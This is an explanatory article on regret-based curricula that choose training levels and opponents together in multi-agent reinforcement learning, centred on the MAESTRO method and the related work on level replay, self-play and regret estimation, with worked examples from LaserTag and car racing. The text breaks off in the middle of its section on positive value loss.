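# Choosing levels and co-players together: regret-based curricula for multi-agent reinforcement learning

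## Levels, co-players and regret

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in a simulated environment, receives rewards for some of its actions, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Agents that learn in one environment against one opponent tend to fail when either changes, so researchers often train agents on a curriculum, a sequence of training situations that shifts as the agent improves. A curriculum can vary the environment, the opponents or, in a joint curriculum, both. A regret-based joint curriculum favours the combinations of environment and opponent on which the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such method for two-player competitive games.

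### One game, two sources of difficulty

LaserTag, one of the two games in the experiments, is simple enough to illustrate most of the ideas. Two agents move about a square grid with walls and try to hit each other with a light beam. Each agent sees only the 5 × 5 patch of squares in front of it, and at every step it can turn left, turn right, move forward, shoot or do nothing. A hit ends the episode, with a reward of 1 for the shooter and −1 for the agent it hit. If time runs out first, neither gets a reward. One agent's gain is always the other's loss, so LaserTag is a zero-sum game.

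A random generator makes the training mazes. It picks a grid size between 5 × 5 and 15 × 15, then a share of wall squares between 0 and 50%, then positions for the walls and the two agents. Sometimes the walls cut the agents off from each other.

How hard an episode is depends on both the maze and the opponent. In a large grid full of walls, the student has to navigate before it can fight, while in a small empty grid it only has to fight. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that the maze and the opponent also interact. An empty grid may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be hardest against one that defends. A student that had only met attackers on open ground could learn to shoot very quickly without ever having to search for an opponent.

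### What regret measures

A *level* specifies everything the environment leaves open. In LaserTag, it is a grid with its walls and starting positions. The agent under training is the *student*, and any other agent in the level is a *co-player* (in LaserTag, an opponent). The *teacher* is the procedure that chooses which levels and co-players the student trains on. It can be a neural network with its own objective or a few lines of sampling code.

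A *policy* is an agent's rule for acting on what it has observed, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects in an episode, usually with later rewards counting a little less. Write V<sup>θ</sup>(π, π′) for the average return of policy π on level θ with co-player π′. The *best response* π\* is the policy with the highest such return for that level and that co-player. Regret is the gap between the two:

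$$\text{Regret}(\theta, \pi') = V^{\theta}(\pi^{*}, \pi') - V^{\theta}(\pi, \pi')$$

Suppose that on some maze, against some opponent, the best response wins 80% of episodes and loses 10%, with the rest running out of time. Its average return, ignoring the discount, is 0.7. If the student wins 30% and loses 50%, its return is −0.2, so its regret is 0.9. On a maze where a wall separates the agents, every policy scores 0, including the student, so the regret is 0. Regret is also 0 if the student already plays as well as possible against the opponent on that maze. A maze-opponent pair with high regret is therefore one that is hard for this student and that some other policy would handle much better.

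Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced regret to the design of training levels for single agents in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They compared it with two older rules. One is *domain randomisation*, which draws levels uniformly at random, regardless of the student's ability. Blocks placed at random on a grid seldom form anything like a maze, so the student rarely trains on one. The other rule trains an adversary to produce the levels that minimise the student's return. This rewards the adversary for making levels impossible, which it can do in their maze experiments by putting the goal out of reach.

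A toy case shows why the second rule is also a poor guide to which policy to prefer. Suppose there are two levels. Solving the first gives a return of 1 and failing it gives 0, while every policy gets 0 on the second. Policy P solves the first level and policy Q does not. Both have a worst return of 0, so the second rule ranks them equally. But P's worst regret is 0 and Q's is 1, so P is better by that measure. Dennis and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the classes, and that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then minimising the largest regret selects a policy that also succeeds on all those levels. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this criterion in 1951 for decisions under ignorance.

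Regret can't be computed exactly because nobody knows the best response, so every practical method uses a *regret estimate*. Dennis and colleagues' own algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second agent on the same level and estimates regret as that agent's highest return over several attempts minus the student's average return.

### The problem with both choices left open

Samvelyan and colleagues extend this framework to several agents under the name *underspecified partially observable stochastic game*. In a stochastic game, several agents act at each step, their combined actions move the environment to a new state, possibly with some chance involved, and each agent receives its own reward. Partial observability means that an agent sees only part of the state, like the 5 × 5 patch in LaserTag. The game is underspecified because the designer leaves a set Θ of parameters free. Fixing them gives a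 level. The aim is a student policy that satisfies

$$\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi} \; \max_{\theta,\, \pi'} \left[ V^{\theta}(\pi^{*}, \pi') - V^{\theta}(\pi, \pi') \right]$$

A *minimax-regret policy* is a student policy whose largest regret, over all pairs of level and co-player, is as small as possible. With one agent, this definition reduces to the single-agent framework of Dennis and colleagues. With several agents, it covers cooperative and mixed games as well as competitive ones, although Samvelyan and colleagues study only competition between two agents.

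The best response π\* in this formula is a different policy for each pair, so it can specialize in one maze and one opponent. The student has to use a single policy everywhere and often cannot tell from a 5 × 5 view which maze it is in. Zero regret on all pairs will usually be out of reach, so the target is a small maximum regret. The formula also includes every possible co-player policy, which no training run can search. In practice the maximum runs over a *population*, a set of frozen policies that the teacher can draw on.

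### Choosing levels

Before 2023, researchers mostly worked on one half of this problem at a time. Domain randomisation was the default for levels, and *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) proposed a simple improvement. The method leaves the random generator unchanged and records the levels it produces. Before each episode, a weighted coin toss decides whether the student plays a new random level or replays an old one, favouring old levels from which the student still has something to learn.

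Prioritized Level Replay computes the score behind that preference from the errors of the value function, which many reinforcement learning algorithms train alongside the policy to predict how much return is still to come. After each episode, it averages the size of these errors over the steps of the episode, and the average becomes the level's score. Jiang and colleagues reason that the errors will be largest at the edge of the student's ability, where outcomes keep changing and are hard to predict. Errors are smaller on levels that the student always fails or has already mastered, because the value function correctly predicts the outcome.

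Two terms then set the probability of replaying level *i*:

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

The first term depends only on the rank of the level's score. With three stored levels and β = 1, the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 give replay shares of 55%, 27% and 18%. A smaller β concentrates replay more on the top level. The second term grows with staleness, which is the number of episodes so far, *c*, minus the episode count *C*<sub>i</sub> when the student last played the level. It is included because the level's score dates from that last visit, and the student has changed since. The coefficient ρ sets the balance between the two terms.

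On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, the method significantly improved returns on unseen levels in 10 games compared with uniform sampling. Combined with an existing image-augmentation technique, it raised test return by 76% over a standard baseline. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still samples its stored levels with the same mixture of score and staleness.

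The original method had no connection to minimax regret until *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) supplied one. The paper models the curriculum as a game between the student and two teachers, one that replays high-regret levels a fraction *p* of the time and one that serves random levels otherwise. At a Nash equilibrium, where no participant can do better by changing only its own choice, the student's largest regret may exceed the best achievable value by up to 2(1 − *p*) times the full range of returns. This bound is weak, and at *p* = 0.5 it rules nothing out because the permitted excess equals the whole range. The weakness comes from the random levels, which pull the student towards policies that do well on unstructured levels at the expense of robustness.

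The robust version fixes this by updating the student's policy only after episodes on levels replayed from the *level buffer*, a stored list of high-scoring levels. The student still plays new random levels, but only so that the algorithm can score them and decide whether to add them to the buffer. All training data then comes from the regret-seeking teacher, and at equilibrium the student has a minimax-regret policy. Jiang and colleagues state that they have no proof that training ever reaches such an equilibrium.

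They also replaced the score, because the raw size of prediction errors does not estimate regret. One substitute counts only the errors where the outcome was better than predicted. The other, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest return the student has achieved on the level and subtracts the value function's current prediction. Both depend on the student's own experience, so they can miss regret on levels it has never solved. The student's best return on such a level is as low as its prediction, so the estimate stays near zero however large the true regret is.

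Training on less data helped. In maze navigation, agents trained with the robust version solved significantly more of the unfamiliar test mazes than agents trained on random levels or with plain replay, after the same number of policy updates. In a car-racing simulator where half of all episodes were replayed, the robust version beat plain replay on 20 tracks copied from Formula One, despite learning from half as many episodes. But training on random tracks alone also produced moderately good drivers, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the game's frequent rewards and to the hairpin turns that random tracks sometimes contain. They add that replay depends completely on the generator, because the buffer can only keep good levels that the generator proposes.

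### Choosing opponents

Methods for picking opponents developed separately, mainly through board games and competitive video games. The simplest is *self-play*, in which the student plays against a copy of itself. The opponent is always about as strong as the student, and no one has to build it. But if strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the student can cycle through these strategies indefinitely, each time learning to beat its latest self and forgetting how to beat an earlier one.

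*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) adapted a remedy from 1950s game theory. Under *fictitious self-play*, the student saves frozen copies of itself as it trains and learns a best response to a uniform mixture of them all. Old strategies never leave the mixture, so the student loses games if it forgets how to beat them. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges in theory to a Nash equilibrium. But the method wastes training in practice, because after a long run most of the saved copies are weak and the student beats them nearly every time.

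DeepMind met this problem with AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy video game StarCraft II. In 2019 Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which draws a frozen opponent B from a set of candidates 𝒞 with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[\text{student beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(\Pr[\text{student beats } C])}$$

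The function *f* turns a win probability *x* into a weight. They used two. The default, (1 − *x*)<sup>k</sup>, favours the opponents that beat the student most often, and a larger *k* sharpens the preference. The alternative, *x*(1 − *x*), favours opponents of about the student's own strength, and they kept it for agents that were struggling, for whom the hardest opponents would offer nothing but defeats. With three frozen opponents the schemes divide the games like this:

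| Opponent | Student's win probability | Fictitious self-play | (1 − *x*)², hardest first | *x*(1 − *x*), closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 0.95 | 33.3% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| Middle copy | 0.60 | 33.3% | 19.9% | 53.6% |
| Strong copy | 0.20 | 33.3% | 79.8% | 35.8% |

Hardest-first weighting gives the early copy almost no weight. If the student later forgets how to beat it, the student's win probability falls and the weight rises again, provided the estimate of that probability is kept up to date. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses the closest-match weighting over the last 32 games with each opponent and mixes in a 10% uniform share, so that every opponent still has some chance of being chosen.

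The evidence that training against past opponents helps is more mixed than the theory might suggest. In Vinyals and colleagues' comparison, plain self-play reached a high rating but forgot more, as measured by its results against the past version of itself that it did worst against. Their main agents used 35% self-play, 50% prioritised play against the whole league of saved players, and 15% play against players they had forgotten how to beat or that specialised in exploiting them. In the card game Big 2, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that self-play against the current policy did slightly better, winning 43.5% of games against the strongest scripted opponent, compared with 40.6% after training on past copies. *Syllabus* (2024), a software library for curricula, ran self-play and both fictitious variants for about 65 million steps of LaserTag,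 and all three did equally well against an opponent that moved at random. However, such an opponent is a poor test of forgetting, and the run may have been too short for any difference to appear.

Jiang and colleagues observe that a stored level is like a past move by a level-making opponent, so replaying levels resembles fictitious self-play, and replaying them by score resembles prioritised fictitious self-play. The two prioritised methods use different criteria. Vinyals and colleagues describe their hardest-first weighting of opponents as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst-case result, the criterion that leads to impossible levels when the teacher controls the maze. This does little harm on a fixed StarCraft map, because some strategy can nearly always beat a frozen opponent. Once the maze varies too, a student may lose because the starting positions are hopeless. Unlike a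 win rate, regret can distinguish such a loss from one caused by weak play.

### Systems that varied both before 2023

Several well-known systems had already changed maps and co-players in the same training run. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018), a population of agents learned Capture the Flag by playing thousands of parallel matches with and against one another on randomly generated maps. The agents eventually exceeded the win rate of strong human players. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams to play hide-and-seek in randomised arenas and counted six successive phases of strategy. For example, hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls. In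 both systems the pressure to improve came from the other agents, and the maps were random.

XLand came closest to choosing levels and co-players jointly. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, defined a task as a 3D world, a game and a set of co-players. They filtered proposed tasks, training the student on a task only if the student rarely scored high on it, the student reliably did better than a policy that acts at random, and the random policy did badly. They checked these conditions by running each policy for ten trial episodes. With one illustrative setting of the thresholds, the student had to beat the random policy by more than 2 points, on a scale up to 900, in all ten. The researchers trained many agents at once and spread the better agents' thresholds through the population. After each generation, they added the best agent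 to the pool of co-players. From the third generation on, the filter picked increasingly strong opponents, though no rule required this. Removing the filter significantly reduced the share of test tasks on which agents earned any reward.

These tests evaluate the world and co-player as a pair, but they do not measure regret, because they compare the student with a random policy rather than with the best response. If the student always scores 0 on a task where a good policy would score 500, the task has high regret, but XLand excludes it because the student does not yet beat random play. This is defensible, since a student that never earns a reward has very little to learn from. However, the criteria were written by hand, tuning their thresholds required a whole population of agents, and the method gives no guarantee about the worst case.

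## Why levels and opponents cannot be ranked separately

Samvelyan and colleagues argue for a joint curriculum because choosing levels and opponents separately can miss the pairs on which the student is weakest. In their baselines, one procedure picks the level, another picks the opponent, and the student plays the resulting pair. The baselines combine two ways of choosing levels (at random, or with the robust version of Prioritized Level Replay) with three ways of choosing opponents (self-play, fictitious self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play).

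### An invented game with twelve pairs

They illustrate the problem with made-up regrets for one student, three co-players and four levels:

| | θ<sub>1</sub> | θ<sub>2</sub> | θ<sub>3</sub> | θ<sub>4</sub> | Mean over levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>A</sub> | **0.6** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| π<sub>B</sub> | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| π<sub>C</sub> | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
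| Mean over co-players | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that ignores the co-player averages each column and picks θ<sub>3</sub>, whose mean is 0.4. A teacher that ignores the level averages each row and picks π<sub>C</sub>, whose mean is 0.35. Together, these choices have a regret of 0.4. The highest regret in the table is 0.6, for θ<sub>1</sub> with π<sub>A</sub>, but the averages don't reveal this pair because θ<sub>1</sub> ties for the lowest mean among the levels and π<sub>A</sub> ties for the lowest among the co-players.

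How much this matters depends on the goal. The minimax-regret criterion judges a policy by its worst pair, so a student could train on θ<sub>3</sub> with π<sub>C</sub> until its regret there was zero and still have a maximum regret of 0.6, unless that training happened to help on θ<sub>1</sub>. Someone who only wanted a high average return would lose less by overlooking one of the twelve pairs. Samvelyan (2024) defends the stricter goal in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, arguing that consistent performance is preferable to excellent results in some settings and catastrophic failure in others, particularly in real-world applications.

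The example goes wrong because the teacher averages regret. If the teacher instead scores each level by its highest regret with any co-player, the levels score 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and θ<sub>3</sub> drops from first place to joint last. Scoring each co-player by its highest regret on any level gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The top level and co-player are now θ<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>A</sub>, which is the right pair. This method works whenever the table has a single highest cell, but it can fail if there is a tie. If the 0.5 were also 0.6, the teacher might combine θ<sub>1</sub> with π<sub>B</sub>, where regret is only 0.1. The teacher also needs scores for pairs to find the co-player with the highest regret on each level, and those scores are most of what a joint choice requires. MAESTRO's rule for selecting co-players uses a similar maximum.

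A further problem arises if the teacher draws levels and co-players at random, favouring high ranks, instead of always taking the top one of each. Suppose it ranks both by their maxima and draws each independently with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as Prioritized Level Replay does when β = 1 and staleness is ignored. The pair with the highest regret in the table, θ<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>A</sub>, then comes up in 26% of episodes. The two pairs with the lowest regret, θ<sub>1</sub> with π<sub>B</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> with π<sub>A</sub>, come up in 13% each, so together they take up as much of the student's training as the highest-regret pair.

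### When separate rankings are safe

Ranking by separate averages does no harm if regret is the sum of a level part and a co-player part:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta, \pi') = a(\theta) + b(\pi')$$

Averaging over co-players then adds the same constant to every level's score, so the level with the highest mean is the one with the largest *a*. By the same reasoning, the co-player with the highest mean has the largest *b*. The largest possible sum combines the two, so the separate choices meet in the best cell. Here is a small example, with the parts in brackets:

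| | Level 1 (0.1) | Level 2 (0.3) | Level 3 (0.2) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player X (0.0) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Co-player Y (0.1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Co-player Z (0.2) | 0.3 | **0.5** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Replacing X with Z raises regret by 0.2 on every level. In the first table, replacing π<sub>A</sub> with π<sub>C</sub> lowers regret by 0.4 on θ<sub>1</sub> but raises it by 0.3 on θ<sub>2</sub>.

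The additive condition is sufficient but not necessary, because separate averages also find the best pair if regret is the product of two non-negative parts. More generally, it is enough that one level gives the highest regret with every co-player and one co-player gives the highest regret on every level. This is plausible if some mazes are harder than others regardless of the opponent, and some opponents are stronger than others regardless of the maze. This condition fails when an opponent's strength depends on the terrain, as it may in LaserTag.

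Averages cause the same trouble when researchers compare agents on benchmark tasks. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show that averages fully explain a table of agents' scores on tasks only if every score equals the agent's average skill minus the task's average difficulty. Anything else goes into a residual. Their decomposition works for regret too. The additive prediction for a cell is its row mean plus its column mean minus the overall mean (0.33 in the first table). For θ<sub>1</sub> with π<sub>A</sub>, the prediction is 0.29 and the true value is 0.6. The highest prediction in the table is 0.42, for θ<sub>3</sub> with π<sub>C</sub>, where the true value is 0.4. Over all twelve cells, the additive part accounts for 8% of the variance. Samvelyan and colleagues' example is therefore an extreme case, and the argument for a joint curriculum depends on how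 closely real games resemble it.

Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that averages shift when someone adds redundant agents or tasks. If two exact copies of π<sub>A</sub> join the population in the first table, the mean for θ<sub>1</sub> rises to 0.42 and overtakes θ<sub>3</sub>, although the student faces no new kind of opponent. This could easily happen in a population of frozen copies of one student, since copies saved close together may play almost identically. Adding copies does not change the maxima. It also does not affect Nash averaging, the remedy they propose, which weights agents and tasks by their shares in the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the table's entries.

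Averaging over levels can mislead with scores other than regret. Suppose the student always beats an opponent on open levels and always loses to it in mazes. If half the levels are mazes, the student's win rate against this opponent is 50%. AlphaStar's closest-match weighting, *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the win rate, would then give the opponent the largest possible weight, even though the outcome is certain on every level.

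### Regret landscapes of trained students

To see whether real games behave like the invented one, Samvelyan and colleagues estimated the same kind of table for students trained with MAESTRO in LaserTag and in their second game, MultiCarRacing. In MultiCarRacing, two cars race around a track and can block or push each other. A track consists of *n* tiles, and a car earns 1000/*n* points for reaching a tile first and 500/*n* for reaching it second, so rewards arrive throughout the race, unlike in LaserTag. The generator draws each track as a smooth closed curve from 12 random control points.

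At the end of training, they took 16 random levels in each game and estimated the student's regret on each level against every co-player in its population. They call the resulting grid a regret landscape. In both games, whether an estimate was high depended on the combination of level and co-player. The cell for the level with the highest mean regret and the co-player with the highest mean regret was again not the highest in the grid.

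This is evidence that the problem exists outside toy examples, but noise could produce the same pattern even if true regret were additive. In a large grid of noisy estimates, the highest cell is often one that was overestimated by chance. Row and column means average out such errors, so the highest cell would often lie outside the row or column with the highest mean. Estimating the same grid several times with fresh episodes would be a good check, because a real interaction between level and co-player should put roughly the same cells on top each time.

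Each landscape also describes one student at one point in training. Regret depends on the student's policy, so another student, or the same student earlier in training, would have a different landscape. By the end, the student has spent its whole training on pairs with high estimated regret, which should have lowered many of the peaks. The landscapes don't show how much a teacher would have lost by ranking levels and co-players separately during training.

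### Estimated regret and useful training

The regret values in the landscapes are estimates. Samvelyan and colleagues used maximum Monte Carlo in LaserTag and *positive value loss*, which counts only the errors where the outcome was better than predicted, in MultiCarRacing. They justify the choice with earlier single-agent results, in which maximum Monte Carlo did better when rewards were rare and positive value loss worked well when they were frequent.

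Later work has cast doubt on both estimates. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested them in a simulator where a robot must reach a goal using only range readings of its surroundings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and compared each level's scores with its success rate *p* and its *learnability*, *p*(1 − *p*), which is the closest-match formula applied to levels. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the robot had already mastered ranked alongside levels it could still learn from.

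Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because it is hard to predict the return when the agent sees so little of its environment. A LaserTag student with a 5 × 5 view is similarly limited. If the estimates behave the same way there, a high cell in the landscape could be a pair that the student already wins fairly often. However, the experiment involved a single agent, so it's unclear how far the result applies to games with opponents. Rutherford and colleagues also found that regret itself works well as a score in settings where they could compute it, which suggests that the weakness is in the estimates.

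Estimated regret may also be too low for the hardest pairs of level and co-player. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) argues that positive value loss measures the wrong kind of prediction error, because it rises when the student does better than predicted, while on a very hard level the student will more often do worse. The paper's alternative, *maximised negative advantage*, finds the point in an episode where the rewards so far plus the predicted future return were highest, and measures how far the student then fell short of that total. A level on which the student was close to winning and then lost therefore gets a high score.

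The new score improved results for every curriculum method that Mead and colleagues tried, though again with single agents. An over-optimistic value function can give high scores to impossible levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. The same rule, applied to pairs of level and opponent, would give zero to any pair in which the student had never won, even if a better policy would win easily.

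Even if regret were estimated perfectly, the pair with the highest regret might not be the best one to train on. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Two T-shaped mazes look identical to the student but have the goal at opposite ends of the crossbar. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong end earns −1. The best policy for each maze always earns 1, but the student can only guess, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1 on both. In the other, ordinary mazes, reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns nothing, so regret is at most 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret ends up alternating between the two T-mazes, where the student has nothing left to learn, and neglects the ordinary mazes, where the student could still improve.

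Beukman and colleagues propose training the student until its worst-case regret is as low as possible, fixing its behaviour on the highest-regret levels, and then repeating minimax-regret training on the remaining levels. This method significantly outperformed standard regret-based training in environments with a lot of regret that no student could remove.

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) addresses this more directly by scoring levels partly on how much they help with others. A level's *co-learnability* is the average fall in estimated difficulty among the levels that the student replays next. TRACED adds this to a regret estimate that combines positive value loss with the errors of a model trained to predict the student's next observation. In maze navigation, the full method raised the average share of test mazes solved by 22% over the strongest baseline after the same number of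 updates, with 6% more computing time. Co-learnability contributed to the gain when combined with the prediction errors.

Choosing opponents as well as levels probably makes regret that training cannot remove more common. Suppose two frozen opponents play in the same LaserTag maze, one always attacking from the left and the other from the right, and the student cannot tell them apart until the first shot. The best response to each opponent watches the correct side from the start, but the student has to hedge, so its regret stays high on at least one of the two maze-opponent pairs however long it trains. A joint teacher that found these pairs would keep returning to them, just as a single-agent teacher keeps returning to the T-mazes.

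## How MAESTRO picks a level and an opponent

MAESTRO ranks levels for each opponent instead of ranking levels and opponents separately. The opponents are frozen earlier copies of the student, and each has a level buffer, which stores the levels on which the student's estimated regret against that copy is highest. Each stored score therefore applies to a particular level with a particular co-player.

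In Samvelyan and colleagues' pseudocode, an episode runs like this:

1. Draw a co-player from the population, strongly favouring the one whose buffer contains the highest estimated regret.
2. Toss a weighted coin to decide between replaying a stored level and trying a new one.
3. For a replay, draw a level from that co-player's buffer, play the episode and update the student's policy.
4. For a new level, take one from the random generator and play the episode without updating the policy.
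5. Estimate the student's regret from the episode and update the co-player's buffer with the result.

After a set number of policy updates, the algorithm freezes a copy of the student and adds it to the population with an empty buffer. Only the student continues to train.

### Drawing the opponent

The algorithm looks up the highest score in each buffer and picks the co-player with the highest of these:

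$$\text{co-player} \in \arg\max_{\pi' \in \mathfrak{B}} \; \max_{\theta \in \Lambda(\pi')} \widetilde{\text{Regret}}(\theta, \pi')$$

Here 𝔅 is the population, Λ(π′) is the buffer of co-player π′, and the tilde marks an estimate. The rule ranks co-players by the highest estimated regret in each one's buffer. MAESTRO then draws the level from the chosen co-player's own buffer. If it picked the level from a separate ranking, it could pair that co-player with a maze that is hard only against a different one.

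A strict maximum would leave the student with a single opponent for long stretches. To prevent this, every member of the population gets a probability of at least λ/*N*, where *N* is the size of the population and λ is a small constant. The top co-player gets whatever is left:

$$1 - (N-1)\frac{\lambda}{N} = \frac{N - \lambda(N-1)}{N}$$

With *N* = 5 and λ = 0.1, the minimum is 0.02 and the top co-player gets 4.6/5 = 0.92. Here is an invented population of that size:

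| Frozen copy | Highest estimate in its buffer | Average estimate in its buffer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 3 | **1.2** | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

Copy 3 ranks first because of one level, although the student has more to gain against copy 4 on a typical stored level. The size of the lead doesn't matter either, so copy 3 is picked 46 times as often as copy 4 despite being only 0.1 ahead.

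This is close to a greedy rule, which always picks the top-scoring option. When Jiang and colleagues tested a greedy rule for choosing levels while developing Prioritized Level Replay, it tended to do worse than drawing levels by rank. Samvelyan and colleagues don't report testing a rank-based draw for opponents, but they compare their rule with two alternatives that keep the rest of MAESTRO unchanged. One draws co-players uniformly, and the other weights them by win rate, as prioritised fictitious self-play does. Across ten training runs of each, students trained with the regret rule learned faster and were more robust than those trained with either alternative. So regret seems to be a useful signal for choosing opponents, but the comparison doesn't show whether putting over 90% of the weight on one opponent is a good idea.

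MAESTRO draws the co-player before it decides whether to replay a level, so the same probabilities apply to new levels. In the example, it pairs 92% of new mazes with copy 3 and 2% with each of the other copies. It pairs each new maze with only one opponent, so it never measures how the same maze would have scored against another copy. It samples the regret table one cell at a time, mostly in the row where it has found the highest value.

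A newly frozen copy has no stored levels, and the pseudocode does not define the maximum of an empty buffer. If the implementation sets that maximum to the lowest possible score, the new copy starts at the minimum probability. It becomes the favoured opponent only when one of its levels scores higher than every level in the other buffers.

### Replaying a level or trying a new one

Once it has a co-player, the algorithm replays a stored level with probability *p* and otherwise generates a new one. The value of *p* is 0.5 in both games. As in the robust version of Prioritized Level Replay, the student learns only from replayed levels. Each buffer keeps its 1,000 highest-scoring levels, so a new level enters a full buffer only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring level there.

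For replays, MAESTRO uses the mixture of rank and staleness from Prioritized Level Replay. How strongly this favours the top level depends on β and the share of draws decided by staleness, which both differ a lot between the games. In LaserTag, β is 0.3 and staleness decides 30% of the draws. The rank weights then fall off as 1/rank<sup>3.33</sup>, so in a full buffer the top level gets about 61% of the replays and the second about 6%. In racing, β is 1 and staleness decides 70% of the draws, so the top track gets only about 4%.

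Multiplying these shares by the co-players' shares gives each pair's share of the student's training episodes. With five frozen copies, the highest-scoring pair in LaserTag would take up 0.92 × 0.61, or about 56%, of the episodes while it scored highest. In racing, with eleven copies, the figure is under 4%. The LaserTag student therefore trains on a very narrow set of pairs at any moment, and variety comes mainly from changes in which pair scores highest.

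Such changes should be frequent, since the algorithm also rescores a pair after replaying it. If a pair ranks at the top because its score was too high by chance, it will probably be replayed soon and get a more accurate score. Pairs stay at the top only if they keep scoring high while the student trains on them. These include pairs whose regret the student could remove and, less usefully, pairs like the two T-mazes, whose regret it can't.

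The same mixture is now used to choose other kinds of training task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) draws tasks with β = 1 but gives staleness a share of only 5%. It trains without a value function, so it scores a task by comparing the rewards within a group of attempts. A group whose attempts all earn the same reward scores 0. *Avalon-M1* also smooths each task's score, giving the newest group a weight of 0.8 and earlier groups the rest, which makes the ranking a little less sensitive to one unusual result.

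### Estimating regret from an episode

Everything so far depends on the score. In LaserTag, the score is maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC):

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right)$$

*R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest return the student has achieved on the level, used in place of the best response's return. *V*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) is the value function's prediction at step *t* of the return still to come, used as an estimate of what the student can currently expect. *T* is the number of steps.

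Suppose the student once won on a maze against a particular opponent, so *R*<sub>max</sub> is 1. When they play there again, the opponent corners the student, and over four steps the predictions fall from 0.2 to 0.1, −0.3 and −0.6. The gaps are 0.8, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6, so the score, which is their average, is 1.15. The result of the episode doesn't affect the calculation unless it exceeds *R*<sub>max</sub>.

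After the first episode on a level, however, *R*<sub>max</sub> is that episode's return. If the student loses its first episode on a new maze, with the same four predictions, *R*<sub>max</sub> is −1 and the score is −0.85. That maze has almost no chance of entering a full buffer, even if a better policy would win there every time. A lucky win could have put the same maze at the top of the buffer. Mead and colleagues point out more generally that MaxMC needs enough attempts on a level for the best of them to approximate the best possible return. MAESTRO's random levels get few attempts before the algorithm keeps or discards them.

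Long games also raise the score. According to Cho and colleagues, the best return in MaxMC is undiscounted, while the value function predicts a discounted return. If MAESTRO does the same, with LaserTag's discount of 0.995 per step, a student that always wins and predicts this perfectly gets a score of about 0.21 if its games last 100 steps and 0.02 if they last 10. The difference is small, since true regret can reach 2, but it would slightly favour large mazes regardless of the student's weaknesses.

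MaxMC suits LaserTag because the only reward comes at the end. In racing, a car collects points throughout the lap. Halfway through, the value function predicts only the points still to come, but *R*<sub>max</sub> counts the whole lap, so the gap between them would grow during the race even for a student that drove perfectly. In their own experiments with frequent rewards, Jiang and colleagues avoided this by comparing the best return with only the first step's prediction.

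For racing, Samvelyan and colleagues use *positive value loss* instead:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda_{\text{GAE}})^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\; 0\right), \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

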